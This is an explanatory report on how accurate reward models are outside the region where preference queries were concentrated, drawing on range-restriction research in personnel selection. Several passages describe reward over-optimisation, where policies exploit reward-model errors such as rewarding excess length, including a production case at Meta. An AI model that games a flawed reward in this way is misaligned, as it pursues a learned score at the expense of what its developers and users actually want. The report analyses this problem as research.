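# Reward model accuracy outside the region where preference queries were concentrated

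## What is a reward model, and why do its training queries cluster near the best outputs?

A reward model is a learned function that takes an output, such as a chatbot's answer or a few seconds of a simulated robot's movement, and returns a score for how good it is. A judge, usually a person but sometimes another model, picks the better of two outputs, and training adjusts the function until the outputs that judges prefer tend to get higher scores. Developers then use those scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system called the policy produces outputs and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

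Developers need a learned reward because most tasks have no rule for checking the answer. A program can test whether code runs or a sum is correct, but no similar test exists for helpfulness or the quality of a summary, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. Developers use comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

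### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. Their loop runs like this:

1. The policy produces a batch of outputs.
2. An acquisition rule (whatever decides which pair the judge sees next) picks two of them, and the judge says which is better. Each such request is a preference query.
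3. Training fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher under the reward model.
5. The changed policy produces new outputs, and the loop starts again.

The judges watched clips of one or two seconds. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 of their comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

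A language model's outputs are its responses to prompts. Many projects do only one round, with a fixed set of comparisons. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes that single round, then extends it to repeated ones. Other projects continue for many rounds. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) took a social chat model through 15 versions, collecting new comparisons as they went.

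### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how preferences arise. It makes the probability of preferring output A to output B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the judge picks A is about 0.73. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. Here, that is about 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one.

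Adding ten points to both scores would change none of these numbers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in general, comparisons can identify only differences in reward, not its absolute level.

### What counts as a good reward model

The most common measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the judge. Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are tested. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) held out 1,000 comparisons from each annotation batch, broke accuracy down by how strongly annotators preferred one response, and concluded that accuracy on the more distinct pairs mattered most for the final chatbot.

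A reward model is calibrated when the probabilities it predicts match the observed frequencies. Among all the pairs where it gives one response a 73% chance of being preferred, judges should prefer that response about 73% of the time. The standard measure, which *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between mean prediction and observed frequency across the bins. A model can be accurate without being calibrated. Multiplying all its scores by ten keeps the order of every pair but turns the 73% into 99.995%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated models on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, also tended to be accurate, though the correlation was imperfect.

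Developers ultimately want a good policy, and neither measure guarantees one. Training a policy is a search for high scores, so a single badly overrated output can matter more than thousands of correctly ordered pairs. A reward model can also fail to order some responses without making the policy worse. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, imagine three responses to a prompt and a reward model that ranks the best one first but cannot order the other two. A policy that always gives the top-scoring response loses nothing. Zhao and Jun still count the missing order as a defect, since they want a reward model to capture the relative quality of all responses.

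### What optimisation does with the scores

Developers rarely maximise the learned reward alone. The usual objective is

expected learned reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training and π₀ the policy it started from. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two are: it is the average, over outputs of the new policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes them than the old one did. The number β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the exact solution. For any given prompt,

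π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy under this objective is just the starting policy, reweighted by the exponential of the learned reward over β.

The exponential is the dangerous part. Take an output that the starting policy produces once in a million tries, and suppose the reward model overrates it, giving it 2 points more than everything else. With β at 0.2, the output's share of the optimal policy rises to about 2%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 99.8%. A test set drawn from the starting policy would almost certainly not contain that output even once. (Real training only approximates this solution, which may be just as well.)

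Over-optimisation means training a policy so far against a reward model that the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against those. Gold reward rose and then fell. When the policy drew n responses and kept the one with the highest learned score, gold reward followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and so peaked at d = a/(2b). They chose this formula using experiments with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of one with n up to 60,000. They think noise in the learned scores would only slow the gains, and they attribute the downturn mainly to outputs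 outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Over-optimisation is relevant to this report because of that interpretation, which they did not test separately.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found similar curves for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak of true reward rose slowly with M, roughly like √(log M), which increases by only about 40% over that range. For their smallest reward models, log M fitted almost as well.

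The same problem has occurred in production at Meta, where the reward model for user traffic rated version 12 of a chat model above its predecessor 70.7% of the time. Successful versions had scored between 50% and 65%. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had moved into regions where the reward model was unreliable, and afterwards they treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

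### Why the queries cluster

Judges can compare only outputs that already exist, and in this loop the policy usually produces them, so the pairs improve as the policy does. Here, the performance frontier means the best outputs that the current policy or pool of candidates can supply, and the queried region means the part of output space that supplies most of the preference queries. The loop makes the queried region follow the frontier, even if no one intends it to.

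Some developers deliberately concentrate queries near the best outputs, for good reasons. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the game of Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of data there. So they trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons of its outputs, added these to the old data, and retrained, repeating the cycle roughly weekly for about five weeks. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose training data included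 the newer comparisons. That data was an even mixture of old and new, so the test supports adding queries near the best outputs but not dropping the rest.

Without fresh queries, Meta's reward models were less accurate on later batches. They ordered 61–74% of pairs correctly in the newest batch they had trained on, but only 50–62% in later ones, where random guessing would get 50%. Later reward models, which were still trained on the old data, did about as well on the old batches as the earlier models had.

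Acquisition rules, which choose the responses to compare, can also concentrate queries near the best outputs. Several come from the dueling-bandit problem, in which a learner has to find the best of many options by comparing two at a time, and time spent on a plainly inferior option counts as a loss. A typical rule, double Thompson sampling, keeps an uncertain estimate of each response's reward. It draws one plausible set of rewards at random and picks the top response, then repeats the process for the second pick. Once the estimates become more certain, both picks come from the few responses likely to be best. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on language-model responses, alongside rules that deliberately pair a strong response with a weak one.

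Human labels are also expensive, especially when they need experts, so spending one on an easy comparison seems wasteful. Zhao and Jun argue that near-ties are the most informative queries. The Bradley–Terry formula gives this some support. Other things equal, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the preferred answer, so it is about 14 times larger for an exact tie than for a pair four points apart. But two terrible answers can also be nearly tied, so choosing close pairs concentrates queries near the best outputs only if most of the candidates were already good.

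### Best in what sense?

"Near the best outputs" can refer to true quality, learned score or kind of output, and the meaning varies between experiments on the problem.

The natural reading of "best" is highest in true quality, but researchers can measure that directly only when they have the true reward, as in a simulated task or with a gold model standing in for people. Learned score is much easier to measure. Bai and colleagues showed that their newer comparisons added more examples at the high end of their own reward model's scores. The same model ordered 74% of pairs correctly in the oldest data and 67% in the newest. Some of that drop is expected, because good responses get similar scores and are harder to tell apart (personnel psychologists call a related effect range restriction). But scores include the model's mistakes, so a queried region defined by score can include badly overrated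 outputs whose true quality is far below that of the region's other outputs.

Outputs of similar quality can still differ in kind, including in language, format, length and authorship. Bai and colleagues trained their reward models only on model-written responses. The reward models strongly preferred a polished but subtly wrong human-written account of American elections to an honest "I don't know", and the researchers suspected that unfamiliarity with human-written responses was one cause. At Meta, the reward model favoured English replies to people writing in Hindi until the team collected extra comparisons to correct it.

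Queries can also cluster near the worst outputs. For their harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke the model and pick the more harmful response. The reward model learned what to avoid from these comparisons, but little about what an excellent reply to a difficult request looks like. Early policies ended up recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

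In all these cases, the Bradley–Terry loss contains terms only for the pairs that judges compared. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, where each response's reward is independent of the others, comparisons therefore provide no information about a response that appears in none of them, and the best guess of its reward remains the average. Real reward models instead score every output by extending patterns from the outputs they trained on. This sometimes works. Bai and colleagues' model, for example, gave lower scores to harmful remarks in an outside dataset quite unlike its training data. It would fail in Gao and colleagues' example of answer length. This leaves open how wrong the scores are for outputs that nobody compared when most of the comparisons came from near the top.

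## What did personnel selection learn from testing only the people already selected?

Personnel psychologists had a similar gap in their evidence long before reward models existed. To find out whether a hiring test works, an employer compares people's scores with their later job performance, but it has no performance data for the people it rejected. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces collected this missing data for one group of trainee pilots by accepting everyone.

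### The pilots

The Air Forces gave aircrew candidates a battery of tests and combined each man's results into a score from 1 to 9, called a stanine. Five was average, and each step covered half a standard deviation. By the end of the war, a man could train as a pilot only if he had passed a preliminary examination and had a pilot stanine of at least 7. But the Air Forces also tested an experimental group of 1,036 men and sent all of them to pilot training, whatever their scores.

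Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, reported each test's validity coefficient, here the correlation between test scores and the outcome of that training. He calculated the coefficients for the whole group and again for the 136 men who would have met the end-of-war standard.

| Test | All 1,036 men | The 136 who would have qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine (the composite) | 0.64 | 0.18 |
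| General Information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument Comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical Principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex Coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger Dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Among the qualified men, the composite looks no better than the arithmetic test, and Complex Coordination, a test of psychomotor skill, looks worthless. Thorndike warned that 136 men were too few for stable values. The exact figures deserve little weight, because an ordinary correlation of zero in a sample that size has a standard error of about 0.09. But that much sampling error cannot explain the composite's fall from 0.64 to 0.18.

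Under the normal rules, the other 900 men would have had no training outcomes, so nobody could have calculated the middle column. A psychologist who had only the right-hand column might well have dropped the coordination test and kept the arithmetic test. Carretta and Ree (2000) conclude in *Pilot Selection Methods* that the restricted figures alone would have led to wrong decisions about which tests to use.

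Thorndike cared about the whole group because the Air Forces would apply the tests to every candidate, so the weights in the composite had to work even for the candidates it would reject. Carretta and Ree also report an objection from the psychologist Damos, who argued that the uncorrected correlation is the most accurate one to report because no organisation tests a completely unscreened population. They reject this and cite the pilots, but her concern about the choice of population was reasonable, and it matters again in the recent dispute.

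### What selection does to a correlation

Range restriction is the reduced spread of scores in a selected group, which changes the correlations measured there. In *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, Dunbar and Linn (1991) simulated 5,000 people whose test scores and job performance correlated at 0.60. Among the half with the highest test scores, the correlation fell to 0.398.

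The test had not become less informative about anyone. A regression line gives the average performance at each test score, and removing the low scorers does not change how the high scorers perform. If the true relationship is a straight line, the line therefore stays where it was. The correlation changes because it also depends on how much the test scores vary:

r = b·s / √(b²s² + σ²)

Here b is the slope of the line, s is the standard deviation of the test scores, and σ is the scatter of performance around the line. In the simulated population, with everything measured in standard deviations, b is 0.6, s is 1 and σ is 0.8, so r is 0.60. The top half of a standard normal distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.60. With that value for s and the same b and σ, r drops to about 0.41, close to the simulation's result.

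When Dunbar and Linn instead selected the top half by performance, the correlation fell by a similar amount, to 0.412, but the regression line also became flatter and started higher. The low scorers who remained had performed unexpectedly well, which raised the low end of the line.

Employers more often select on some other variable, such as an overall impression or a mixture of several tests. Psychologists call selection on the test itself direct, and selection on something correlated with it indirect. In the third simulation, the selection variable correlated at 0.90 with the test and 0.60 with performance. Keeping the top half on that variable cut the test's correlation with performance to 0.414 and flattened the regression line. The scatterplot showed almost no sign of selection apart from slightly less spread.

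Selection can also reverse the ranking of two tests. Dunbar and Linn consider two tests that correlate at 0.50 with each other. One correlates at 0.50 with performance and the other at 0.45, and the employer selects on the better one.

| Share selected | Better predictor, used to select | Weaker predictor, not used |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
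| 30% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.30 |

When the employer hires 60% of candidates or fewer, the better predictor looks like the worse one, because selecting directly on it lowers its measured validity more. An employer that tried out a new test on its current staff would therefore tend to overrate it relative to the test used to hire them.

Selection can distort the correlation between two predictors even more. In *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) simulated two predictors that correlated at 0.50 and kept the top half on the sum of the two. Among those selected, the correlation fell to 0.05, because someone with a low score on one predictor could get a high total only by scoring very well on the other. When the two predictors were uncorrelated to begin with, the same selection produced a correlation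 of −0.47.

### Pearson's correction

Karl Pearson published a remedy in 1903. Direct selection leaves the slope and the scatter alone, so the correlation in the selected group, together with the change in spread, is enough to work out the correlation in the whole group:

R = rK / √(1 − r² + r²K²)

R is the correlation in the unselected group, and r is the correlation in the selected group. K is the standard deviation of test scores in the unselected group divided by that in the selected group. Suppose r is 0.277 and the unselected group's scores are twice as spread out, so K is 2. The numerator, rK, is 0.554. The denominator is the square root of 1 − r² + r²K². That sum is 1 − 0.077 + 0.307, or 1.23, so the denominator is 1.109 and R is 0.50.

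The correction formula uses the spread of the rejected candidates' test scores, which employers often have, and requires no performance data from those candidates. In 20 classes of wartime pilots, about 137,000 men, Thorndike found that the stanine's median validity was 0.41 before correction and 0.52 after. Another method, which required no assumption about how performance was distributed among the selected men, gave 0.50.

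The experimental group allows a rough check on the theory. The top 13% of a normal distribution has a standard deviation about 0.43 times that of the whole. Applied in reverse to the whole group's correlation of 0.64, Pearson's formula predicts a correlation of about 0.34 among the qualified men, but Thorndike found 0.18. The sample was small enough that chance could account for much of the gap. It may also partly reflect the separate examination the men had to pass and the cap on stanines at 9, which compressed the top scores.

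When selection is indirect, a longer version of the formula gives the right answer, but it needs data on the variable the employer selected on. Dunbar and Linn applied it to their third simulation and got 0.590, against a true value of 0.60. When they treated the test as the basis for selection, they got 0.540.

That error is small, but it can be much larger for correlations between predictors. In the 2007 simulation, the correction for direct selection raised the correlation only from 0.05 to 0.07. Sackett and colleagues then examined data from 1,787 medical and dental students in Belgium, admitted on a composite that included a science test and a cognitive test. The two tests correlated at only 0.13 among the students. The correct formula estimated a correlation of 0.46 among all applicants, while the simple one would have given 0.16.

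Often nobody recorded what the selection was based on. In 2004, Hunter and Schmidt proposed a correction for that situation, known as Case IV. As *Revisiting Case IV* points out, the correction assumes that the unrecorded basis for selection is connected with performance only through the test, and no one can check this assumption.

### When the assumptions fail

Pearson's correction assumes that test scores and performance have a straight-line relationship, with the same scatter around the line at every score. Both assumptions have to hold among the rejected candidates too, and the selected group provides no evidence about whether they do. Data from twenty hired engineers might fit a straight line perfectly even if performance drops sharply among weaker applicants.

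The correction tends to be too small if the line is flatter at extreme scores than in the middle. It can be too large if the line is steeper there or the scatter shrinks. Dunbar and Linn summarise simulations in which Dunbar varied both features. With the right formula and half of the candidates selected, the average error was never more than about 0.02 on Fisher's z scale, which is close to the correlation itself for small values. With only a tenth selected, the average error was −0.006 when the assumptions held, −0.124 when the slope fell at the extremes, and +0.043 when the scatter fell there. Using the simple formula without knowing the true basis for selection gave an error of −0.148 even when the relationship was perfectly linear.

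Other researchers have tested the correction on data where they knew the right answer. Booth-Kewley took complete records from seven Navy technical schools, removed those of students with low selection scores, and tried to recover the original correlations. The corrected values were generally closer to the originals than the uncorrected ones, though often too high. This is decent evidence for correcting, at least when the researcher knows how the selection worked.

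Thorndike described a problem that no formula of this kind can fix. Even when the Air Forces sent only abler men into training, administrators wanted instructors to fail about the same percentage. He suspected that more of the failures were then for reasons other than flying ability. If so, "passing" meant something different in the selected classes than it would have if everyone had trained.

Even when every assumption holds, the correction magnifies sampling error. For a sample of 100 and a corrected correlation of 0.50, Dunbar and Linn give these figures:

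| K | Correlation in the selected group | Its standard error | Standard error after correction | Extra people needed to regain the lost precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.381 | 0.085 | 0.098 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.277 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 117 |
| 3 | 0.189 | 0.096 | 0.198 | 328 |

At K = 3, the correction removes the bias, but the corrected estimate of 0.50 is very imprecise, with a rough 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

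In 1979, the economist James Heckman offered a different approach, which first estimates each person's chance of being selected and then adds a term based on that chance to the regression. Dunbar and Linn note that such methods are more flexible but require stricter assumptions about the selection process. Heckman's method also needs scores for everyone who applied.

### The dispute over how much to correct

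For about two decades, the standard reference on hiring methods was a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which combined the results of many earlier studies and reported only corrected validities. In 2022 Sackett and three co-authors argued that many of its corrections had been far too large. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, give the old and new estimates side by side:

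| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Biographical questionnaires, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Some of the changes come from newer data, but many come from the treatment of range restriction. The argument is about the value of K that researchers put into Pearson's formula, not the formula itself.

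Predictive studies test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired, while concurrent studies test current employees. Normally only predictive studies show how spread out the applicants' scores were, so most estimates of K come from them. K can be large if the employer used the test to hire. Employees in concurrent studies were usually hired on some other basis, so the spread of their scores on the new test may have hardly shrunk. About 80% of the studies in these summaries are concurrent, yet researchers had applied the large K to all of them. Sackett and colleagues advise making no correction when K is unknown.

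The result varies depending on K: an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36 if K is 1.5, but only 0.26 if K is 1.06. Both values of K come from studies of a US government test, the General Aptitude Test Battery. Hunter based the old figure for cognitive ability on an earlier set of those studies. He had no applicant scores, so he used pooled employees from many jobs instead and estimated that applicants' scores were 50% more spread out than employees'. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues repeated the analysis on a newer set of about 38,000 people, adjusted for the pooling, and got 6%.

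Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argue that restriction in concurrent studies can be severe. They think the test under study could plausibly correlate up to 0.90 with whatever the employer originally used to select people. They add that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme, and that their opponents measured restriction with a method that understates it.

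The first of these points matters most. If an employer hires the top 30% using a measure that correlates at 0.50 with the test, the spread of test scores shrinks by about 10%. If the correlation is 0.90, it shrinks by more than a third. Sackett's team answers that different selection methods generally correlate at 0.50 or less. Their critics fairly reply that employers often hire on composites, and a composite of two unrelated tests correlates at 0.71 with each of them. But that applies only if the test under study was part of the composite, and in a concurrent study it usually was not.

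In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) add that a lack of information about range restriction does not mean that none occurred. They prefer to estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national figures, adjusted downwards. They also cite a 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues as evidence that predictive and concurrent studies find similar validities. The Sackett team pointed out that Oh and colleagues had quoted only part of the sentence. For cognitive tests, the review found average validities of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies that did not use the test for hiring, and 0.26 in those that did. This fits the claim that using the test for hiring restricts its range more, although the studies may also have differed in other ways.

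In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), the Sackett team said they had never opposed correction where the necessary information exists. They accept that some concurrent studies have heavy restriction, but they think such studies are uncommon enough that leaving out the correction causes little error. They have the stronger case on the old cognitive-ability figure, mainly because of the newer government data. Their general rule is harder to defend, since making no correction amounts to estimating that K equals 1.

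Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*. The revised ranking corrects some methods for range restriction and not others, so a difference between two methods may reflect the corrections rather than the methods' true validity. They want researchers to treat every method alike and show how the results change under different assumptions. The objection seems right, and it casts more doubt on the ranking than on the individual estimates. *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection* (Le, Oh and colleagues, 2025) develops a new correction for indirect selection and tests it in simulations.

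Part of the disagreement is about what counts as performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* compares results from a large US Army project in which cognitive ability, after correction for range restriction, correlated at 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency. Several of the critics have since written a joint article, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

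The newest data mostly point towards smaller corrections. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) compared employees with applicants at two organisations where, as in the pilot experiment, the applicant groups had no range restriction. The validities did not differ significantly, and correcting the employees' figures for range restriction would probably have made them too high. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* combined 153 samples from this century, totalling 40,740 people. The average correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after, so the uncorrected figure is low as well.

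Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, offer one explanation for the decline. They analysed 649 validity coefficients from four periods and found that applicants for a given occupation had become more alike in cognitive ability, which they attribute to rising education and employers' degree requirements. Corrections based on the national spread of ability are therefore now too large, and in about three-quarters of cases the proper correction is minimal. But on their account, much of the selection now happens before anyone applies. K can thus be small when measured against today's applicants and large when measured against the whole workforce, and an employer thinking of dropping its degree requirement would need the second figure.

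## Does the personnel-selection result carry over to reward models?

Only part of the personnel-selection result carries over to reward models. A reward model's measured accuracy drops among similar outputs, just as a test's validity drops among people already hired, but that drop is harmless by itself. The danger for a policy comes from the assumption behind Pearson's correction that the relationship found among people hired also holds among those rejected.

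The terms correspond roughly like this:

| Personnel selection | Reward models |
|---|---|
| Test score | Learned reward |
| Job performance | True quality |
| Employees, whose performance is known | Queried outputs |
| All applicants | Everything a policy might produce |

The parallel in the first row is inexact because an employer usually starts with a finished test and then checks it on the people it hired, whereas training builds a reward model from the comparisons themselves. A closer parallel is an employer that uses its current staff's records to decide how many points each answer on an application form should earn. Selection can then distort the scores as well as the estimate of how good they are.

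Theorists sometimes assume that a reward model is accurate in the region where preference queries were concentrated. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) assumes that the learned reward is close to the true one on average over samples from the starting policy, which it treats as typical outputs. This assumption places very little limit on the error for rare outputs.

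### Attenuation: lower accuracy among similar outputs

Personnel psychologists report correlations, while developers of reward models count correctly ordered pairs. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, connected the two. If two quantities have a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the probability that the higher of two cases on one is also the higher on the other is

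1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, gives an example from Karl Pearson's data, where the heights of fathers and sons correlated at 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's. For Thorndike's pilots, the composite's 0.64 in the whole group converts to about 72%, and its 0.18 among the qualified men to about 56%.

The second figure is only approximate, because selection cuts off one end of the distribution and the remaining distribution is not normal, but the error can be small. In the population that Dunbar and Linn simulated, with a correlation of 0.60, the formula gives 70% for everyone. For the half with the highest test scores, the formula gives 63% with Dunbar and Linn's restricted correlation of 0.398, which matches a direct calculation.

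Attenuation, the drop that comes only from the narrower range, affects even a flawless reward model. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward for every output, and judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Judges will agree with the reward model on 88% of pairs that are two points apart, but on only 55% of pairs that are 0.2 points apart. A developer who tested the model only on pairs 0.2 points apart might conclude that it had learned almost nothing.

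Real reward models also make errors of their own, which matter more when the outputs are close in score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that a model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap between the two scores is smaller than the gap itself. In a simulation with 16 items, they spaced the true scores evenly without changing their order, so that no two were very close. Networks trained on comparisons based on the new scores ordered more pairs correctly, especially when there were few comparisons. The improvement was greatest for the pairs with the smallest gaps.

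Low accuracy among excellent outputs is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is inaccurate elsewhere. If its errors were the same size across the whole range of quality, its accuracy would be higher on a more varied set of outputs. However, its errors might be larger on outputs that aren't excellent.

### When selected queries do no lasting harm

Extrapolation, which means applying a fitted relationship outside the region that supplied the data, can work. If the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relationship everywhere, choosing pairs by their observed features does not bias the fit.

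Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short derivation and credits the original analysis to the statistician Shimodaira. For any single pair, the true preference probability minimises the expected loss over the judge's possible answers. The true parameters give this probability for every pair, so they minimise the average loss whatever mixture of pairs the developer chooses, because the mixture only changes the weights in the average.

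Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger result in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. With enough data, ordinary maximum likelihood (here, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss) performs as well in the new region as any method can, up to a constant factor. The paper's examples include logistic regression. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features is a logistic regression on the differences between two outputs' features.

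The error bound of Ge and colleagues is proportional to Tr(I_T·I_S⁻¹)/n. Here n is the number of training examples, I_S measures how much information the training inputs provide about the parameters, and I_T measures how much errors in the parameters matter in the new region. (Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.)

For example, if the reward is w·x with a true w of 1, and the queries are spread evenly between x = 0.6 and x = 1, the standard error of w after 1,000 comparisons is about 0.39. The predicted gap between x = 3 and x = 1 is 2w, so its standard error is about 0.78, for a true gap of 2. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.25. Making the queried region twice as wide would roughly halve the error without any extra labels. In this example, narrow queries make the estimate less precise but do not make it converge to the wrong value.

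For this guarantee to hold, the choice of pairs can depend on the outputs, including their learned scores, but not on the judge's answer. If a developer discarded every comparison that contradicted the current reward model, a pair on which judges split 73 to 27 would look unanimous. Ge and colleagues also assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. Choosing pairs based on earlier answers breaks that assumption, although the argument about a single pair does not depend on why the developer chose that pair.

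The queries must also vary in every respect that affects the reward. If every queried output is in English, the comparisons contain no information about how the reward should depend on language. Formally, I_S must be invertible. A model that can represent almost any reward can also represent many different rewards that agree on every queried pair and disagree elsewhere. This makes Ge and colleagues' remark that modern models are expressive enough to be "approximately" well specified less reassuring, though it may be true.

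### A perfect fit that fails at x = 3

Suppose x is an answer's length divided by the ideal length. The true reward rises as x until x = 1, then falls as 2 − x. All the queries have x between 0.6 and 1, and the reward model can only fit a straight line.

The best line is r(x) = x, and it is perfect in the queried region. It puts every pair in the right order and predicts every preference probability correctly. A held-out test from the same region would find nothing wrong, and a million more comparisons there would leave the line where it is. An answer three times the ideal length is another matter:

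| | Reward at x = 1 | Reward at x = 3 | Chance that x = 3 beats x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1 | 3 | 88% |
| True | 1 | −1 | 12% |

Pearson's correction would not reveal the problem. The learned and true rewards correlate perfectly in the queried region, and the formula returns 1 for any K when r is 1, but the actual correlation is zero over outputs spread evenly between 0 and 2.

The model is misspecified because no straight line matches the true reward everywhere, and the best line depends on where the queries are. Its slope would be −1 with queries between 1 and 2, but zero with queries spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the model would then predict 50% for every pair. Wider queries would make this reward model much less dangerous at x = 3 but useless near the ideal length. Besides wider queries, the model needs to be able to fit a nonlinear reward.

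Pukdee and colleagues prove a general version of this. The average Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the KL divergence between the judges' true preference probabilities and the model's predictions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The paper's guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs that the judges compared, even when the model can match the judges exactly.

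*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) finds the same kind of weighting in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Under misspecification, the trained policy can have a lower average reward than the initial policy.

### Missing features and inconsistent preferences

Concentrating queries on the best outputs can also distort the fit inside the queried region if the reward model lacks a feature that affects quality. Suppose quality is the sum of clarity and accuracy, which are unrelated across all outputs and have equal variance, and the model has a feature only for clarity. In the better half of the outputs, the two correlate at −0.47, as in the simulation by Sackett and colleagues. Clearer answers in that half tend to be less accurate, so the model learns only about half the correct weight for clarity.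 This is the indirect selection that concerns personnel psychologists, and it carries over to reward models almost unchanged.

The Bradley–Terry assumption can also be wrong. Suppose judges prefer A to B and A to C 52.5% of the time each, and B to C 62% of the time. No set of scores fits all three figures, because A's lead in score over C would have to equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest, although judges prefer A to both of the others. If the developer had compared A with each of the others but never B with C, A would have scored highest. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of such a reversal and describes the fitted reward as a compression of human preferences that depends on which pairs judges compared.

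Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting reward model can depend on the policy that supplies the response pairs, even with unlimited data. They prefer a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the judge's choice directly, because it doesn't require preferences to fit a single scale. They concede that, with limited data, its predictions may still depend on which responses judges compared.

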